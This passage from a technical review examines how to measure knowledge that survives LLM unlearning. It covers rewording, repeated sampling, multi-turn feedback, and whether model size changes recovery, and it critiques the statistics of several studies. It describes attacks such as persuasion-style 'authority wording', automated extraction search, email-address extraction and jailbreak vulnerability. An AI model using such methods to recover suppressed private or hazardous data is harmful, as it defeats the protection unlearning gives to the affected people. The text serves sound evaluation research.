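In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) use a second model to reword each question, then have the unlearned model answer every version several times. They keep a rewording only if the average probability the unlearned model assigns to its own answers is at least as high as for the original question. They found that more confident answers usually went with more leakage.

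In their example, they asked an NPO model for the full name of a TOFU author born in Kuwait City on a given date. It answered "Rashed Al-Kuwaiti". When they replaced "full name" with "complete name", called the author imaginary and wrote the date differently, it gave the correct name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model is unlikely to guess that name, so the fact had survived unlearning. But one answer to each version can't show that the rewording led to the correct answer, because the model might have given the same name if asked the original question again.

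Their procedure then puts the scores for all wordings into one pool. If the evaluator takes the average of the pool, a wording that leaks often can disappear among several that don't. Calculating the leak probability separately for each wording would avoid this. With $k_w$ answers to wording $w$, each leaking with probability $p_w$, the chance of at least one leak is

$$P = 1-\prod_w (1-p_w)^{k_w}$$

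If a fact has a 4% chance of appearing in each answer to one of four wordings of a question, and no chance under the other three, sampling 25 answers to each wording has a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. Sampling all 100 answers from one of the other three wordings would never reveal it.

### When the tries are not independent

These formulas require each try to be independent of the others. Answers sampled in separate conversations with the same settings meet this condition if the system keeps no memory of earlier sessions and doesn't reuse stored answers. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so 100 tries count as one.

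Tries within one conversation depend on each other because the model reads its earlier answers. The chance of at least one leak is then

$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of a leak on try $i$ given that all the earlier tries failed. Feedback can make $q_i$ rise. A model that guesses among four options and avoids the ones already rejected finds the right answer within three tries 75% of the time, compared with 58% for independent guesses. It can also stay near zero. In Pan and Wang's computer security test, the Llama model unlearned with GA repeated a rejected answer more than 90% of the time, so telling it that it was wrong added little to the first try.

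To measure leakage over several turns, an evaluator should run the whole conversation many times from the beginning and calculate the share of runs in which the fact appears. Each complete conversation is then one independent try.

### Choosing and reporting k

The right number of tries depends on who might be asking and whether they can recognize the answer. An evaluator with an answer key can spot one correct reply in 100. Someone looking for a stranger's birthplace may see Paris 40 times and the true city twice, and has no reason to prefer the true one. Many tries help much more when the person asking can check each answer, for example by trying a password. When they can't, a better measure is how often the most frequent of the $k$ answers is correct.

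A small $k$, perhaps 1 to 10, fits an ordinary user who asks again a few times. An automated program can ask thousands of times, and anyone who has downloaded the model can do so without the developer noticing. In those cases, an upper limit on each fact's leak probability is more useful than a score at one value of $k$.

A larger $k$ doesn't always make surviving knowledge easier to detect. In the TOFU results, the gap between the original model and the retrained reference grew from 11.9 points with one answer to 28.3 with 32, then shrank to 26.4 with 128 as the reference got more questions right by guessing. An evaluator can run these two models first to find the most informative range of $k$, and should fix $k$ before testing the unlearned model.

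The ranking of methods can also change with $k$. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO at every value of $k$ up to 64 answers but more at 128. A report should therefore give the whole curve of leakage against $k$ for the original, unlearned and reference models. It should also state the temperature, the top-p setting, the scorer's error rate and the number of tries per wording.

Sampling 200 answers to each of the 400 TOFU questions took only about 10 minutes, and scoring them took another 30. Across 25 repeats of one evaluation, the result at $k = 128$ had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. This reflects the randomness of sampling but not the error from the choice of questions, which adds about 2 points even with 400 questions.

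## Comparing models of different size

Most of the models in these tests have between 1 and 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest chatbots. If recovery changed with size in a regular way, an evaluator could test small models, which takes less compute, and predict how large ones would behave.

*The Limits of Obliviate* (Shah and Le, 2025), the first version of the persuasion study, reported that authority wording raised factual recall of Harry Potter by 128% in OPT-2.7B but by only 15% in Llama-2-13B. Shah and Le suggested that larger models recognize an attempt to draw out suppressed information, while smaller ones treat a reworded question as a new question. They saw grounds for "cautious optimism" that scaling might eventually make unlearning robust, but warned that the pattern might level off or reverse in much larger models.

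### The pattern depends on the subject

In the revision by Shah and colleagues, the pattern no longer holds in every case. The table shows the correlation between model size and the gain from authority wording, where a negative value means that larger models gained less. The p-values and the last column are calculated from the revision's results using the logarithm of model size, as the revision's own correlations also appear to be.

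| Subject and method | Size and relative gain | p-value | Size and point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, WHP | −0.92 | 0.08 | −0.51 |
| Harry Potter, GA+KL | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| Senators, WHP | +0.87 | 0.13 | +0.83 |
| Senators, GA+KL | −0.12 | 0.88 | +0.99 |

For Harry Potter, larger models had smaller relative gains under both methods, as in the first version. For the senators, larger models had larger relative gains under WHP, but size and relative gain were almost unrelated under GA+KL. When gains were measured in percentage points, the correlations between size and gain were much weaker for Harry Potter and strongly positive for the senators under both methods.

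Each correlation uses data from four models. With four data points, the usual p-value for a correlation $r$ is exactly $1-|r|$, so $|r|$ must exceed 0.95 for the p-value to fall below the customary 0.05. Only one of the four correlations with relative gain is that strong.

Shah and Le reported their original correlation as −0.926 in one place and as an average of −0.89 in another, with a p-value below 0.01 for the average. A correlation of −0.89 across four models would have a p-value of 0.11. They may have counted several wordings per model as separate observations, but testing one model with more wordings adds no information about other sizes.

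### Point gains and relative gains

If every model gains the same number of points, the models with the lowest direct recall have the largest relative gains. The point gains were almost equal for Harry Potter under GA+KL, at 16.3, 16.3, 17.0 and 15.7 in order from the smallest model to the largest. With standard errors of up to about 4 points, these four gains are indistinguishable.

The next table compares the smallest and largest models under GA+KL. It adds a third measure, the point gain divided by the recall lost to unlearning.

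| Subject and measure | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, point gain | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Harry Potter, relative gain | about 380% | 98% |
| Harry Potter, share of lost recall regained | 48% | 38% |
| Senators, point gain | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Senators, share of lost recall regained | 15% | 62% |

For Harry Potter, the larger model looks about equally vulnerable, much less vulnerable or slightly less vulnerable, depending on the measure. For the senators, it looks more vulnerable on both measures shown. The share of lost recall that was regained comes closest to measuring how much forgotten knowledge returned, but it is the least reliable measure here because the study's tables imply different starting recall for the same model.

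The relative gain is also very sensitive to small errors when direct recall is low. OPT-2.7B gained 16.3 points, or 380%, so its direct recall must have been about 4.3%, with a standard error of up to 1.2 points. If its recall with authority wording had stayed the same, the relative gain would have been about 275% with direct recall 1.2 points higher, and about 560% with direct recall 1.2 points lower.

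A developer worried about leaks might care more about recall than about relative gain. With authority wording, recall was about 21% for OPT-2.7B and 32% for Llama-2-13B. The larger model gave more factual answers even though its relative gain was only a quarter of the smaller model's.

To and Le's automated search, which used the same four base models, also produced larger point gains in the larger models. After WHP, the gains were 5 and 8 points in the two smallest models and 45 and 38 in the two largest. Relative gains can't be calculated for the two smallest models because they started at zero. The larger models also produced far more references before unlearning, so the search had more to find.

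### What else differs between the four models

The smallest model is the only one from the OPT family, so its results could equally be due to its family or its size. In To and Le's test, it produced no Harry Potter references even before unlearning, unlike the three Llama models. The Llama models also come from two generations with different training data.

Without OPT-2.7B, there is little evidence of a size effect for Harry Potter under GA+KL. The relative gain was 106% for Llama-3.1-8B and 98% for Llama-2-13B. The two Llama-2 models, which are the closest match, had point gains of 16.3 and 15.7.

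Shah and Le unlearned every model with a batch size of 1, the same learning rate and three passes over the data. These settings don't necessarily produce equally strong unlearning in every model, because the same learning rate can greatly change one model's answers and barely affect another's. WHP, for instance, lowered direct recall about senators by 30 points in the smallest model but by only 5 in the largest.

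For Harry Potter, GA+KL showed the opposite tendency, lowering recall by 34 points in the smallest model and 41 in the largest. A correlation between size and recovery therefore also reflects how much unlearning lowered each model's recall. Under WHP, even the two Llama-2 models differ in more than size for Harry Potter, because the 7-billion-weight version is the one Eldan and Russinovich released, which was trained with a much lower learning rate.

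Model size could also affect the judges' scores, because the judges rated how factual a response was without seeing the question. A larger model may write more checkable sentences on any topic, whether or not it has recovered an unlearned fact.

### Reasons to expect more recovery, or less

Larger models learn more from the same text, so unlearning has more to remove. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added invented facts to the training data of models from one family, the smallest with 179 million weights, and found that the smaller models answered questions about those facts less accurately.

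*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in attempts to extract real email addresses that models had memorized. With a blank email header as the prompt, a Pythia model with 410 million weights produced 88 real addresses, and one with 1.4 billion produced 263. The number of addresses rose with model size for all three styles of prompt tested. None of these models had undergone unlearning, so the results show how much memorized data there is to recover but don't measure how well unlearning hides it.

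Larger models may also follow instructions and corrections better. If unlearning leaves a fact in the weights, a model that makes better use of being told "that answer is wrong" has a better chance of recalling it. Pan and Wang's two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, are too close in size to test this.

A larger model may give more consistent answers to differently worded requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured vulnerability to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Average vulnerability was 0.784 for models with 150 million weights, 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion.

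That resistance may not carry over to unlearning. A model trained to refuse learns to recognize a kind of request, and a larger model might recognize it in more of its possible wordings. Gradient ascent only makes certain answers unlikely. It doesn't teach the model which requests to refuse, so a larger model's greater skill at recognizing requests may not help it resist persuasion.

Larger models could keep more knowledge after unlearning but reveal a smaller share of it. They are probably also better at inferring answers they never learned, so a helpful prompt could improve their accuracy more than a smaller model's without recovering any unlearned knowledge.

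### Several sizes of one family

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) compared models from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained each model on TOFU's invented authors, made it unlearn 20 of them, and asked it both the original questions and reworded ones. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one.

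Before unlearning, larger models scored higher. According to curves fitted to the results, a 14-fold increase in size doubles the score on the original questions but raises it by only about a third on reworded ones.

They then applied SimNPO and their own method, MASC, which compares each token of the forgotten answer with the ten most probable alternatives. On TOFU, MASC counts a token as still dominant if it has more than 70% of the eleven tokens' combined probability. Training stops once no more than 47.5% of the tokens it checks are dominant. Models of every size therefore have to meet the same standard, however many training steps that takes.

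The unlearned scores in the next table come from the fitted curves. The first two rows are measured scores for Qwen models before they saw any text about the authors.

| Model and wording | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the authors, original | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Before any training on the authors, reworded | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| After SimNPO, original | 0.38 | 0.38 |
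| After SimNPO, reworded | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| After MASC, original | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| After MASC, reworded | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The unlearned scores hardly change with model size, and the reworded questions did slightly worse than the originals for both the smallest and largest models. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that the memorization left after unlearning is largely independent of size. For MASC, the stopping rule may produce some of this stability on the original questions, because it holds every model to the same limit on that wording. The reworded questions are the better test, and on them the larger MASC model scored a little lower than the smaller one.

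The first two rows make the flat scores harder to interpret. The unlearned 0.5-billion-weight models score well above the same-size model never trained on the authors, while the unlearned 7-billion-weight models score slightly below theirs. The small models may have kept more of the material they were meant to forget, or training on the retain set may have taught them how TOFU answers are usually phrased, which raises the overlap even when the facts are wrong.

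A retrained reference at each size would distinguish these possibilities, but the study reports one only for Llama-2-7B. That reference scored 0.40 on the original questions, and the unlearned 7-billion-parameter Qwen models score close to that. The results don't show whether the small models would score close to retrained references of their own size.

Krishnan and colleagues tested unlearning on four models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights, all built on GPT-2, an older OpenAI design. As the models got larger, unlearning removed more of their ability to answer questions about the researchers' invented people but less of their ability to complete those people's biographies.

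Differences in initial knowledge don't explain this pattern, since the researchers report about 99% accuracy on the biographies before unlearning for the models whose training they plot, including the smallest and largest. The pattern held for both gradient ascent and SimNPO. A larger model may have more room to change how it answers questions without disturbing what it uses to complete a biography. But these models are tiny, and the researchers directly unlearned only question-and-answer pairs, not the biographies.

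The two studies are compatible if size matters only when the test is very different from the unlearning data. Reworded questions are similar to that data, so unlearning may carry over to them about equally well at every size. Completing a biography, by contrast, draws on the training that originally taught the model the fact. Testing both formats on the Qwen models would show whether this explanation is right.

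Neither study sampled multiple answers to the same question or held a conversation before asking the scored question. *Leak@k* sampled many answers but used a different model for each benchmark, so its results can't show an effect of model size.

### A test that would isolate size

To test for a correlation with model size, an evaluator would need one family with more than four sizes. The correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 0.05 level with six models, or 0.71 with eight. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and each has a chat version that evaluators can use in conversation tests. Repeating the unlearning with several random seeds would show how much results vary between models of the same size.

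The evaluator should train every model on the same invented facts until all of them answer direct questions about those facts equally well. Otherwise, a larger model may leak more simply because it learned more. This experiment would measure how well unlearning hides a given amount of knowledge. A second experiment could give every model the same amount of training, allowing larger models to learn more, to measure how much leakage a developer should expect in practice.

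The strength of unlearning also has to match across model sizes. The evaluator would train each model until its direct recall falls to the level of a retrained reference model of the same size, and check that its general ability is intact. Using the same number of steps for every model would repeat the problem in the Shah study.

Each model size needs its own reference model because larger models may gain more by inferring answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewording a question raises a small unlearned model's accuracy from 20% to 30% and its reference's from 20% to 24%. The same rewording raises a large unlearned model's accuracy from 20% to 38% and its reference's from 20% to 32%. The large model gains 18 points and the small one 10, but subtracting each reference's gain leaves a recovery of 6 points for both.

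All models should then get the same set of tests: reworded questions, sentence completions, a "wrong" message with the first choice barred, an earlier conversation and repeated sampling. For repeated sampling, *Leak@k* offers a compact way to compare whole curves:

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

The leakage with $k$ answers is $L_k$, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly the remaining questions leak as $k$ grows. On TOFU, $\gamma$ was 0.359 for the original model, 0.223 after NPO and 0.155 for the retrained reference. An evaluator could plot the differences in $L_1$ and $\gamma$ between the unlearned model and its reference against model size.

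The scorer should check answers against a key, and the report should include the direct and changed recall for every model so readers can calculate whichever gain they prefer. The test also needs many questions. With 200, the standard error is about 6 points for a single estimate of recovery and about 9 for the difference between two sizes. To detect a 5-point difference at two standard errors, the evaluator would need roughly 2,500 questions, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares the models question by question.
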